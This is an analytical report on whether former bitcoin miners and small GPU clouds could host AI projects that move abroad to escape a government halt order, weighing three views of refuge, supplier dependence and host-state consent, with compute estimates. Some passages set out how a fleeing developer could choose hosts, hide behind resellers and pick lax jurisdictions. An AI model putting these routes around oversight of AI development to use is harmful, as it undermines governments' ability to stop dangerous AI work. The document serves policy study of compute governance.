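# Former Cryptocurrency Miners and Small GPU Clouds as Private Hosts for AI Projects That Flee a Halt Order

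## What converted miners and neoclouds are, and what a fleeing project would ask of them

Bitcoin miners are companies that fill warehouses with specialised computers to validate transactions on the Bitcoin network, which pays them in new coins. Since about 2023, many of the larger ones have turned some or all of their sites over to artificial intelligence (AI), and a company that has done this is a converted miner. Converted miners work in the same market as neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run AI models. Both kinds of firm are far smaller than the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are often their customers.

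Some of these firms have sites, or at least a registered office, in countries with few rules on AI. If a state issued a halt order, a binding instruction to stop training or running certain AI systems, a developer unwilling to obey might try to move its project abroad to one of these firms. Whether the firm could host the project without any government having agreed to protect it would depend largely on what the firm owns, whom it already serves and where its machines are.

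### From mining to AI

Miners moved into AI because mining stopped being profitable. The hash price is what a miner earns per unit of computing power, usually quoted in dollars per petahash per second per day. ForkLog's *Capitulation or evolution* puts it at around $55 in the third quarter of 2025. By that December, total costs exceeded revenue at most of the listed miners that one data provider tracks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025). The monthly average hash price fell to a record low of $27.70 in June 2026, according to a mining report by the asset manager CoinShares, summarised in The Block's *Bitcoin price recovery unlikely to lure AI-focused miners back, CoinShares says* (2026). Miners spent an average of about $75,500 in cash to produce a bitcoin that quarter, and bitcoin ended the quarter at $58,400.

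Prices have recovered somewhat since, but CoinShares does not expect the miners who left to come back. It estimates that AI work brings these companies a yearly profit of about $1.5 million per megawatt (MW) of electrical power, the usual measure of a data center's size, compared with $500,000 for mining. Some have also made it harder to return to mining. Core Scientific, a large US miner, paid nearly $42 million to cancel an order for new mining machines, and Keel, formerly Bitfarms, stopped mining altogether in June.

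Miners had electricity to sell, more than any skill with computers. The Texas grid operator has received requests for 430 gigawatts (GW) of new connections, mostly for data centers, according to Advisor Perspectives' *CoinShares Content Hub*. Adrian writes in *KI-Infrastruktur*, also using CoinShares' data, that the national queue is about 2,600 GW and that projects that came into operation in 2025 had waited a median of more than five years. A miner with a live substation skips that queue. But a conversion costs $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, compared with at most $1 million for a plain mining hall, because AI servers need far more cooling, networking and backup power.

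CoinShares argues on Advisor Perspectives that the scarce input is sites connected to power, not semiconductors. This may well be right for a customer in good standing with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. A fleeing project, meaning a developer that moves its work abroad to escape a halt order, would instead face a shortage of chips. Many countries have spare power, but few companies outside the big markets hold large numbers of advanced GPUs.

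A few firms became GPU clouds more easily because they already mined with GPUs. CoreWeave, now the best-known neocloud, began in 2017 by using GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It was already renting its GPUs to other users when Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. Bitcoin miners could not repurpose their machines this way because those machines can only mine.

Listed bitcoin miners have moved less far into AI than forecasters expected. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported that they were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year, and a CoinShares analyst quoted by Advisor Perspectives expected roughly 80%. *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026) reported that by November another CoinShares manager put the actual share at about a third, with half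 possible by year-end. CoinShares sells a fund of mining shares, which is a reason to treat its projections with some care.

According to CoinShares, as cited by Adrian, miners had signed AI contracts worth more than $100 billion for over 4 GW of capacity by the middle of 2026, but were billing for only about 550 MW, or some $1.1 billion a year. Those numbers are already too low. In the third quarter Core Scientific alone billed for 485 MW and took in $215.4 million from AI tenants, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). IREN, an Australian converted miner, earned another $200 million from AI and only $28 million from mining, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. At that rate, the two companies together would earn about $1.7 billion a year from AI.

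Other large contracts are for buildings that are still unfinished. Hut 8 (2026), a converted miner with headquarters in Miami, reports leases worth about $26.6 billion and expects to hand over its first data hall in the second quarter of 2027. Lease totals like this are a poor measure of how much refuge a host could offer, because capacity under contract in effect belongs to somebody else, and a developer that has to move within weeks can't use a half-built hall. A better measure is how many chips the host has already installed and how many of those are free.

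### Landlords, GPU owners and resellers

These companies run at least three different businesses, though the press tends to call them all AI clouds. The differences determine who could help a fleeing project and who would know about it.

The landlord leases out a building with power and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. Tyler Page, chief executive of the converted miner Cipher Digital, says his company is "not a neo-cloud" for this reason, in Asianet Newsable's *CIFR Stock Drops After Q3 Revenue Miss*. Cipher signs long leases with creditworthy tenants, who fit out the halls. One of them, which the company describes only as a top AI lab, recently extended its lease from 10 years to 20. A landlord can lock the doors and cut the electricity. It knows its tenant's identity and finances well, but it can't see what the chips compute or whom the tenant accepts as customers.

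A GPU owner buys the chips itself and sells access to them. For its five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft, for example, IREN agreed to buy the GPUs from Dell for $5.7 billion and run them for Microsoft, according to CoinGeek's *block reward miners cant pivot to ai fast enough*. This kind of host controls the chips outright and can reassign them to another customer. It sees who pays, how many machines they use and how heavily they use them. It may see much less of what the customer runs, especially if it rents out "bare metal", whole servers on which the customer installs all of its own software.

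Resellers own neither the building nor the chips. Some are brokers that take large blocks of capacity and divide them among customers. Others, such as the marketplace Vast.ai, let owners list spare GPUs for strangers to rent by the hour. The reseller holds the customer's account and can close it, while the owner of the hardware may not know who the customer is.

One data center often involves several of these businesses. CoreWeave owns GPUs but rents much of its space, including from Core Scientific under 12-year agreements worth $10.2 billion. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) lists a $35 billion deal between Anthropic, the AI developer, and Lambda, a neocloud, that leads to a Texas data center built by Hut 8, with Nvidia also involved. In such a chain, the company named on the data center can be two or three contracts away from the people who train the model. That distance is a procurement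 detail for a legitimate customer, but a developer fleeing a halt order would find it attractive, even though each additional company could also pull out.

Landlords earn less than GPU owners but take less risk. TheEnergyMag estimates that most landlords earn $140 to $200 per megawatt-hour of electricity, about what the newest mining machines bring in. GPU owners earn several times as much: IREN about $807, HIVE Digital Technologies of Canada $924 and Bitdeer of Singapore about $1,213. But they have to pay for the chips, and they bear the loss if the chips sit idle or become outdated. Bitdeer's AI cloud cost more to run than it earned, even though its figure was the highest in the group. An owner of half-empty GPU racks therefore has a reason to look for a fleeing project, at least until its lenders find out, while a landlord with a 15-year tenant has no such reason and nothing to offer.

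### The firms and where their machines stand

| Firm | Origin | Legal home | Sites | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Ethereum miner | United States (Delaware) | United States and Europe | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta |
| Core Scientific | Bitcoin miner | United States (Delaware) | United States | CoreWeave |
| IREN | Bitcoin miner | Australia | Texas and British Columbia | Microsoft |
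| Nebius | What remained of the internet company Yandex after it sold its Russian business | Netherlands | Finland, the United States and others | Microsoft, Meta |
| Bitdeer | Offshoot of Bitmain, the Chinese maker of mining machines | Cayman Islands, with headquarters in Singapore | United States, Norway, Bhutan, Ethiopia; AI also in Malaysia | Mostly its own mining; some AI cloud customers |
| HIVE | Cryptocurrency miner | Canada | Canada, Sweden, Paraguay | Mostly its own mining; some AI cloud customers |
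| Phoenix Group | Miner and dealer in mining machines | United Arab Emirates | Emirates, Oman, Ethiopia, North America | Mostly its own mining |

A company is often registered on one continent and keeps its machines on another. IREN is Australian, but its largest campus is in Texas. Bitdeer is registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Singapore, and it recently bought another 200 acres in Texas. Anyone who looks only at registration will overestimate how much of this industry is beyond the reach of Western governments.

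The large AI sites are overwhelmingly in North America and Europe. Of six campuses that feature in converted miners' recent announcements, four are in Texas (IREN's at Childress, Cipher's Barber Lake and Black Pearl, and Hut 8's Beacon Point), one is in Louisiana (Hut 8's River Bend), and one is in Malaysia (Bitdeer's). Two other converted miners, Core Scientific and TeraWulf, which has a long lease to Anthropic, operate only in the United States, so including their campuses would raise the US share. This is only a sample, but it is consistent with Advisor Perspectives, where the CoinShares analyst names dependence on the Texas grid as a risk for the eight largest listed miners, who run about 2 GW at roughly 50 sites.

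Mining itself is far more scattered, because a miner needs cheap power and little else. CoinShares' *The convergence of Bitcoin mining and AI* describes operators who set up next to flared gas or surplus renewable power. ForkLog reports that when margins shrank, firms such as HIVE and Bitdeer looked for cheap hydropower in Paraguay and Ethiopia, while AI tenants took over the best sites in the United States and Europe. Mining and AI are therefore increasingly in different places. A bitcoin mine in Ethiopia has electricity, but it may not be suitable for training a model.

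The firms with sites in the most unusual places also have the smallest AI businesses. In the second quarter of 2026, Bitdeer earned $14 million from its AI cloud and $197.1 million from mining-related work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Publicly Listed Bitcoin Mining Firms Shift Resources Toward AI and Computing Apps*. At TheEnergyMag's estimate of revenue per megawatt-hour, $14 million corresponds to an average load of about 5 MW. The same calculation gives roughly 4 MW for HIVE, which earned $8.8 million from AI and other high-performance computing in its latest quarter. Core Scientific bills for about fifty times the two firms' combined load.

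This could change fairly quickly. HIVE's chief executive wants the company to go from 10% AI to 40%, and Bitdeer has secured $800 million in purchase commitments for its Malaysian data center, so much of the new capacity is already taken. If those customers leave, Bitdeer has little in reserve. Daodu notes that it held just 47 bitcoin at the end of September, down from about 2,000 a year before, because miners are selling their coins to pay for construction.

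### The case, and what "lax" means in it

In the case considered here, a government issues a halt order that binds an AI developer, and the developer decides to continue the forbidden work in another country. A private company there, the host, supplies the computing power or the building. The host state, the country where the data center stands, has promised nothing to the developer or the host. The case excludes state-owned data centers and campuses built under agreements between governments, because there a state has already taken sides. A home state is any country with legal authority over the developer or the host through incorporation, headquarters, owners, staff or a stock listing, so there can be several. For example, a Cayman company with a New York listing and a data center in Malaysia is subject to more than one government.

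What the developer needs from a host depends on what it manages to bring. If it brings its own chips, it needs only a landlord, but it must first get the hardware out of the country, which is slow and conspicuous. If it brings only its staff and the model's files, it needs a GPU owner with free machines. If it wants to hide its identity, it will prefer a reseller and will probably have to accept less capacity, scattered across several places. In every case it needs uninterrupted service until the work is done, which usually takes months for training a large model, and a host that will keep serving it after the host's suppliers and bankers start asking questions.

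A fleeing project also needs a lot of money. TheEnergyMag's median for AI cloud revenue is about $941 per megawatt-hour. At that price, 10 MW of GPUs used around the clock costs about $82 million a year, and 100 MW costs more than $800 million. A host would presumably charge a fleeing project more than the median.

No AI developer is publicly known to have moved abroad to escape a halt order, with or without a private host. A partial parallel is China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, after which operators shipped many of their machines to Kazakhstan and the United States, where private companies hosted them. Within months the industry was running again abroad. But China mostly wanted the miners gone and made little effort to follow them, and mining machines run for years with hardly any help from their maker. A government that halted an AI project because it thought the project dangerous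 would care as much about what happened abroad as at home. The episode is therefore better evidence about the logistics of moving than about how a government would pursue a project that fled.

A country is lax, for this purpose, if no law there allows an authority to stop the work, if such a law exists but nobody enforces it, or if the authorities will not cooperate with the home state. The amount of AI legislation a country has is a poor guide to this. A strict statute on chatbots or hiring software may not give any official the power to shut down a training run, and a country with no AI law can still close a data center through its electricity, planning or licensing rules. In the United States, for example, a CoinShares count cited by Adrian found at least 225 moratoria and other limits on data center development across 30 states. At the time of the count, 151 of those limits were still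 in force, and they restrict building regardless of what the machines inside would compute.

Weak enforcement helps a project mainly while the project stays unnoticed. An inspector who visits a GPU hall sees racks and cables, and most governments employ nobody who could tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. That lack of expertise protects the project much less once its home state tells the host government which building it is in.

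Cooperation therefore matters most, and it is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. A halt order has no force abroad unless the host state chooses to enforce it, whether by treaty, through its courts or by calling the power company. The host state's laws are not enough to predict that choice, because its government decides when a request arrives, in light of the particular project and the foreign government asking.

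## Three views on whether private firms could shelter a fleeing project

A host government that hasn't promised to protect a project may still leave it alone, at least for a while. People disagree about how far a private company could get in that time, and about who could stop it. Hardly anyone has written on this exact question, but researchers have written a good deal on three related ones: whether strict rules drive AI companies abroad ("regulatory flight"), whether governments can steer AI by controlling computing power ("compute governance"), and what export controls, the rules on sending chips and other sensitive goods abroad, can achieve. Their work supports three answers.

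On the refuge view, private firms could shelter a fleeing project without any government behind them. On the dependence view, chip vendors, financiers and home-state law could stop such a firm wherever its machines are. On the consent view, a large firm can keep hosting only as long as the state where it operates tolerates it, so that state effectively decides whether a project gets shelter.

### The refuge view

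The people who come closest to stating the refuge view are those who worry about regulatory flight, and they state it as a warning. Pieced together from what they wrote, the argument is roughly this:

1. Many companies in many countries rent out GPUs, and some of them badly need customers.
2. A customer can use rented GPUs from a distance, so the developer has to move files and perhaps some staff, but no machines.
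3. These companies choose their sites and customers for profit, and a halt order doesn't bind a company with no ties to the state that issued it.
4. One willing company is enough.

So some company will probably take the project, and no government has to agree to it.

Heim, Fist and colleagues give the best-known version of the warning in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They propose that companies that rent out computing power help enforce AI rules by checking who their customers are, keeping records of large training runs and cutting off developers who break the law. They warn that if one country did this alone, providers and their customers might move to places with lower standards, and high-risk projects would end up where scrutiny is weakest. The move could be easier because many countries already have data centers and customers use them remotely. Some governments might encourage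 it, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

Their remedy is for countries to adopt similar rules so that nobody gains by moving. They suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering.

None of this shows that developers would move. Heim and colleagues call for research on how far businesses would go to avoid oversight. They also focus mostly on duties to report and submit to checks, which a company can weigh against the cost of moving. A company under a halt order has much less to weigh, so the warning may understate the pressure to leave.

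*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports the third premise. Harithas writes that hyperscalers and neoclouds "operate on economic logic, not national security priorities". They go where power is cheap, obstacles are few and incentives are generous, and the United States can't always count on those places. He was writing about a US rule, since withdrawn, that would have capped each country in a large middle group at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027. He read the caps as an admission that the US could not police every data center and could only try to keep spare chips scarce. Without the caps, spare chips are easier to get. But a company that follows profit will also drop a customer who endangers the rest of its business, so his argument supports the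 refuge view only where the fleeing project is worth more to the host than what the host could lose.

The refuge view depends most on its fourth premise. As a made-up example, suppose that 50 companies could host the project and that each has a 5% chance of saying yes, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one accepts is then about 92%. If only five companies are large enough, it falls to about 23%. And if all 50 depend on the same chip vendor and the same few banks, they may well all refuse together, so having 50 would be little better than having one. For the refuge view to hold, there must be many capable hosts with different suppliers.

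Heim and colleagues doubt that a developer could get around a shortage of large hosts by splitting the work among small ones. When they wrote, training a large system required chips in one place. They also reason that a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold at every provider would need more than ten providers for a next-generation model, and that finding even ten with enough capacity would be very hard.

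### The dependence view

The fullest statement of the dependence view is Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a blog post from an AI safety research organisation. "Frontier" companies are those that build the most capable models of the day. The post is about developers and says little about hosts, but most of the reasoning carries over:

1. A host needs advanced chips, credit and legal standing, which includes being able to sign contracts, hold bank accounts and keep its managers out of prison.
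2. Each of these comes from a few places, and most of those places are in the United States or exposed to its law.
3. The US government can threaten the suppliers with the loss of something worth more to them than one customer.
4. The suppliers will therefore drop the host, or the host will drop the project before it comes to that.

So the home state can stop the host without sending anyone near the data center.

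The chip market fits the second premise well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the data center GPU market at over 90%. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Redwood Research argues that Washington could threaten manufacturers' access to US equipment and software to stop them from supplying a company that had left. Banks are in a similar position, because nearly every major bank wants to do business in the United States. Without them, a company would struggle even to pay salaries.

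Redwood Research also describes two legal powers that need no new vote in Congress. Under US export rules, taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign parties, if he finds an unusual threat from abroad.

The political signs suggest that a president would use them. In November 2026 Donald Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centers in other countries, according to Daly and Cooper's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, so the threat is weak evidence of what the law will be, but it is better evidence that a US government would care where the machines are. The Commerce Department has also begun to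 require licenses for advanced chips bound for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. One commenter there asked how its argument could be consistent with the US letting Nvidia sell chips to China. The author answered that chip exports earn money for American companies, whereas a departing developer takes money away, and that a government can tighten exports later but can't easily bring a company back. Another commenter said a developer could move to Europe and keep renting American data centers. This wouldn't help a developer escape a halt order, because the American data centers would have to obey it, though it might suit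 a company that dislikes the political climate. A third commenter thought investors alone settled the question, since by his figures US venture capital reached $340 billion in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe.

The argument is weaker for the projects most likely to flee. Redwood Research considers a company that would have to move millions of chips, and notes that smugglers often deal in batches of a few thousand. A small project might need only a few thousand, and it could rent chips that are already abroad. Redwood Research also accepts that people could leave with their own money, but objects that the company would then lose its lead over its American rivals. If the halt order also stops those rivals, a slow start abroad may be good enough.

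A host keeps the chips it has already installed even if its vendor and bank cut it off, so the dependence view holds only if the cut-off hurts the host before the project finishes. The argument also relies on American power. A developer that fled a smaller country's halt order would have little to fear from Nvidia or the banks unless Washington took that country's side.

### The consent view

The consent view is also a reconstruction, mostly from work on compute governance and from proposals for international agreements:

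1. A data center large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide.
2. It needs land, electricity, customs clearance for its chips and visas for foreign staff, and the host state can withhold any of them.
3. The host state has police, who can enter the building and switch off the machines whatever the contracts provide.
4. A private company can't resist this, and it can't move a large data center quickly.

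So a large host runs only while the host state puts up with it, even if no official ever made a decision about it.

The first premise comes from Sastry and colleagues, who write that large data centers cost up to several billion dollars, need a complicated process for permits and power, and are mostly easy to find on satellite images. They allow that someone might conceal one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. A former bitcoin mine would be a natural place to try, since the grid operator is used to its heavy demand for power, and finding the building is still easier than finding out that the project is inside.

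Sastry and colleagues also stress that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. This supports the refuge view, because a willing owner can keep the machines running however much a foreign government objects. On the consent view, however, the owner holds the chips only because the host state allows it.

People who want to prevent flight also tend to aim their proposals at states. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid its parties to fund, host or supply prohibited research. A country that signed it could hardly let a private company on its soil host such research, but a country that stayed out would have no such duty. To bring in the holdouts, Heim and colleagues suggest a "club" in which only countries that enforce the common rules can buy cutting-edge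 chips, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a similar plan. Both plans combine the consent and dependence views, because they use control over chips to change what the host state is willing to tolerate.

A host may also be able to buy tolerance. The law article *AI regulation* describes how companies that profit from weak rules can share the gains with local governments, which then have a reason to keep the rules weak. Officials might leave a host alone for years because it pays large taxes and electricity bills, without ever promising to in writing. It is harder to find a state that can ignore objections from the United States. One commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that there "isn't really anywhere to leave to", because every country rich enough to be useful is a great power or in the sphere of one. Others proposed Canada and Saudi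 Arabia, but the first commenter did not accept Canada.

A weakness of the consent view is that it can explain almost any outcome. Its supporters can say that the state tolerated any host that survives and stopped tolerating any host that closes. To be worth testing, the view has to predict that a large host will close soon after the host state turns against it, even if the host still has chips and money, and that pressure from the home state will mostly fail while the host state stays friendly.

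### Would anyone leave?

All three views assume that some AI projects would want to flee. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a forum post by someone who had worked on model AI legislation at the advocacy group CAIP, disputes this. It argues that leading technology companies already pay enormous rents and high taxes to stay in places like Silicon Valley. If they won't move a hundred miles to save a few billion dollars a year, they are unlikely to move halfway around the world to avoid rules whose aims they broadly share. The post adds that their staff might refuse to uproot their families. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who dismissed companies' threats to leave as "just theater" and "just negotiating leverage."

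One commenter replied that investment would move even if companies didn't, since a company can keep its headquarters and build its next data center elsewhere. Another answered that a company would still be subject to American rules unless it stopped doing business in the United States altogether, which seemed implausible. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, had earlier said he did not know how far US rules would apply to a company abroad or whether AI developers could effectively move.

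The argument from rent and staff is persuasive about moderate regulation but less so about a halt order, because a developer barred from doing the work at home gains nothing for that work by staying close to its engineers and customers. Most large developers would probably still stay, since they would have products to sell and permitted research to do. Those who left would more likely be small, very committed breakaway groups. Such a group needs fewer chips and attracts less notice, which suits a private host, but it has far less money to pay for hosting.

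Data center capacity abroad could grow regardless of halt orders. Local opposition to data centers in the United States is pushing developers to look at other countries, according to Sunnucks in *Data center diaspora*. One consultant he quotes thinks training sites are more likely to go abroad than the systems that answer American users, which have to stay near those users. An executive in the same article calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus", since the capital, chips and customers remain in the United States.

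### Five questions on which the views part

The refuge view requires only that one host succeed, but the other two are claims about every large host, so a few clear exceptions would seriously weaken them.

| Question | Refuge view | Dependence view | Consent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: do private hosts have enough suitable machines free? | Yes, at one host or a handful | Perhaps today, but not once the chips age | Only at sites too large to hide |
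| Chip supply: can vendors and their governments disable or starve a host? | No, the installed base lasts long enough | Yes, through new chips, parts and software | Yes, but mainly by pressing the host state |
| Money: can lenders, backers and tenants force a host to drop the project? | No, some hosts need the project's fees more | Yes, and usually before any court acts | Only if the host state lets no local money replace them |
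| Legal reach: does home-state law bind a host abroad? | Not a host without ties to the home state | Yes, since nearly every host has some tie | Only as far as the host state helps |
| Host-state tolerance: does a host need the host government's consent? | No, its inattention is enough | Consent can't save a host without suppliers | Yes, and this settles the matter |

The first question is whether private hosts have enough capacity, because the other four don't matter for a project too large for them to host. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, according to data from the research group Epoch AI in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). That leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries, and private hosts own only part of it. They may therefore have enough for a breakaway group but not for a frontier company. The other four questions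 depend heavily on speed. A bank that takes a year to act, or a ministry that takes two, may be too late to stop a four-month training run.

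## Whether former mining sites and small clouds can do frontier AI work

A fleeing project needs enough suitable chips, in a building that can power and cool them, for as long as its work takes. Training a model as large as the biggest of 2025 would occupy tens of thousands of chips for many months, and few private hosts own that many. But running an already trained model can take as few as 16 chips.

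### What a mining site keeps and what it lacks

Bitcoin mining machines are useless for AI. Their chips are hardwired to compute a single hash function, SHA-256, which they repeat trillions of times a second with slightly different inputs until a result falls below a target. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which those circuits cannot do. It also requires a lot of memory next to each chip and fast connections between chips, which mining chips lack. A mining company that moves into AI therefore has to clear out its machines. *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch* (2026) reports that IREN is now doing this to make room for GPUs.

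| | Bitcoin mine | Hall for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Chips that compute one hash function | GPUs with large memories |
| Cooling | Mostly fans and outside air | Liquid piped to the chips in dense racks |
| Backup power | Little or none | At least for storage and networking |
| Outside connection | An ordinary internet line | High-capacity fibre |
| Links between machines | Almost none | A fast network that joins every chip |
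| Cost per megawatt, without the machines | About $0.75 million | $3.6 million to $15 million |

The miner keeps its land, substation and grid connection, which saves time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large AI data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

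Converting a mine can be much quicker. Riot Platforms, a US miner, leased 25 MW of an existing building at its Rockdale campus in Texas to the chip company AMD, and planned to deliver the first 5 MW in January 2026 and the rest by May, according to Blockspace. HIVE expected its mine at Boden in Sweden to earn money from AI about nine months after construction began, according to Value The Markets' *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden*. Those were the companies' own plans, and such plans slip. IREN postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February because a customer wanted a network upgrade at IREN's Texas site, according to IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026). Even five months would be too slow for most fleeing projects.

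Riot's conversion was also cheap. The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) gives a budget of $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt, less than half the usual minimum of $8 million. That is still nearly five times the $750,000 per megawatt that IREN gave its investors in 2024 as the cost of a mining hall. AMD later doubled its space to 50 MW, so it was presumably satisfied with the building.

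Cooling is the hardest thing to add. Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* reports that the newest GPU racks often draw 120 to 180 kilowatts (kW) each, that anything above 30 to 40 kW needs liquid cooling, and that almost no mining site has it. Riot has redesigned the standard data center building for its other Texas campus, at Corsicana, to handle equipment this dense. The new version can run entirely on liquid cooling and supports 168 MW of computing equipment, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW, Cuts Coinbase Loan Rate* (2026).

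A fleeing project could avoid most of this trouble by using older chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws about 10 kW, so air can cool a rack holding three of them. A converted mine in a poor country is also more likely to get these chips than newer ones.

The power supply must handle sudden jumps in demand, because thousands of chips in a training run start and stop their calculations together. ASHRAE, an engineering society, tells operators to plan for moments when chips draw up to 50% more than their rated power. Backup power matters less than in a bank's data center, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a power failure may erase only minutes of work. GPU halls in countries with reliable grids therefore often have too few diesel generators to carry the full load (Analysys Mason, 2026). A host in a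 country with frequent blackouts would need full backup, and many of the countries with the cheapest power for miners have weak grids.

### Training, further training and running

A developer can use a host for pretraining, further training or inference. Pretraining builds a model from scratch using an enormous body of text. Further training changes the behaviour or abilities of an existing model. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and a project that escapes with its weights may need only further training and inference.

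A large model's weights are easy to move. DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 671 gigabytes, which a typical home internet connection could upload in about a day at 60 megabits a second. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would run on two eight-chip servers.

Serving the public takes much more computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had around a billion users and used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, split roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The inference half works out to nearly 900 H100s per million users. A small neocloud could therefore host a modest commercial service, and a project that used its model only for its own research could start with a few racks. But if the project wanted to run thousands of copies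 of the model as researchers, it would soon use as many chips as it could afford.

How much computing further training needs depends on what the developer wants from it. Covenant-72B, an open model with 72 billion weights, is an example at the low end. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, pretrained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and then used about 14.8 billion more to turn it into a chatbot. The second stage used about 1.3% as many tokens as the first, so it took very roughly 1.3% as much computing.

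Reinforcement learning takes more computing. In this kind of further training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Developers use it to improve reasoning, which a halt order might well be meant to stop. They rarely publish how much computing it takes, so the amount could be anywhere from a small fraction of what pretraining uses to a large one.

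### How long a training run takes

The length of a pretraining run follows from a division:

days = total operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do in a second on paper, utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which the developer xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest published for any model as of September 2025. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take

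5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 146 days.

The same run would take about four years with 10,000 chips and about 40 years with 1,000. But even 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export controls.

A smaller, more realistic target is a model of the previous generation, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, which took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The table applies the formula to both sizes, for clusters that Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists as already installed. The table counts each of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as 2.3 H100s.

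| Cluster | Chips | GPT-4-sized run | Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (United States) | 42,000 H200 | 2 weeks | 11 months |
| Voltage Park (United States) | 24,000 H100 | 3 to 4 weeks | 20 months |
| Deutsche Telekom (Munich) | 10,000 B200 class | 4 weeks | 21 months |
| Naver Cloud (South Korea) | 4,000 B200 class | 9 weeks | 4 years |
| E2E Networks (India) | 1,024 B200 class | 8 months | 17 years |

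These times are rough estimates. An H100 is in theory twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a team that could train at this lower precision might nearly halve them. The formula also leaves out delays from replacing chips that fail during the run, and the experiments that come before a final run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A team that brought its results and methods along could skip many of those experiments.

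The largest models of 2026 may have used more computing than Grok 4, though their developers haven't published figures. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier models had been growing about fivefold a year. One more year at that rate would bring a training run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take 100,000 H100s two years. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing, so a run the size of GPT-4's should produce a considerably better model today. Within weeks or months, the private hosts in the table could train a model well behind the frontier, but only the largest could match the frontier of mid-2025 within a year.

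### The largest clusters and who owns them

Neoclouds' clusters in North America and Europe are about ten times the size of private companies' clusters elsewhere. Besides the clusters in the table, Air Street Press lists 13,800 of Nvidia's latest chips that the AI developer Mistral has installed in France. In Asia, Naver and the Japanese company SoftBank have the largest clusters, with 4,000 chips each, and SK Telecom in South Korea has about 1,000. Naver and SoftBank are large national companies with many other businesses to protect, so they are unlikely to host a project fleeing a halt order.

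Air Street Press relies on public information and estimates, so it may well miss private clusters, but other evidence is consistent with its findings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. They describe a 100 MW data center, which could hold about 70,000 H100s, as large but no longer big enough for frontier training.

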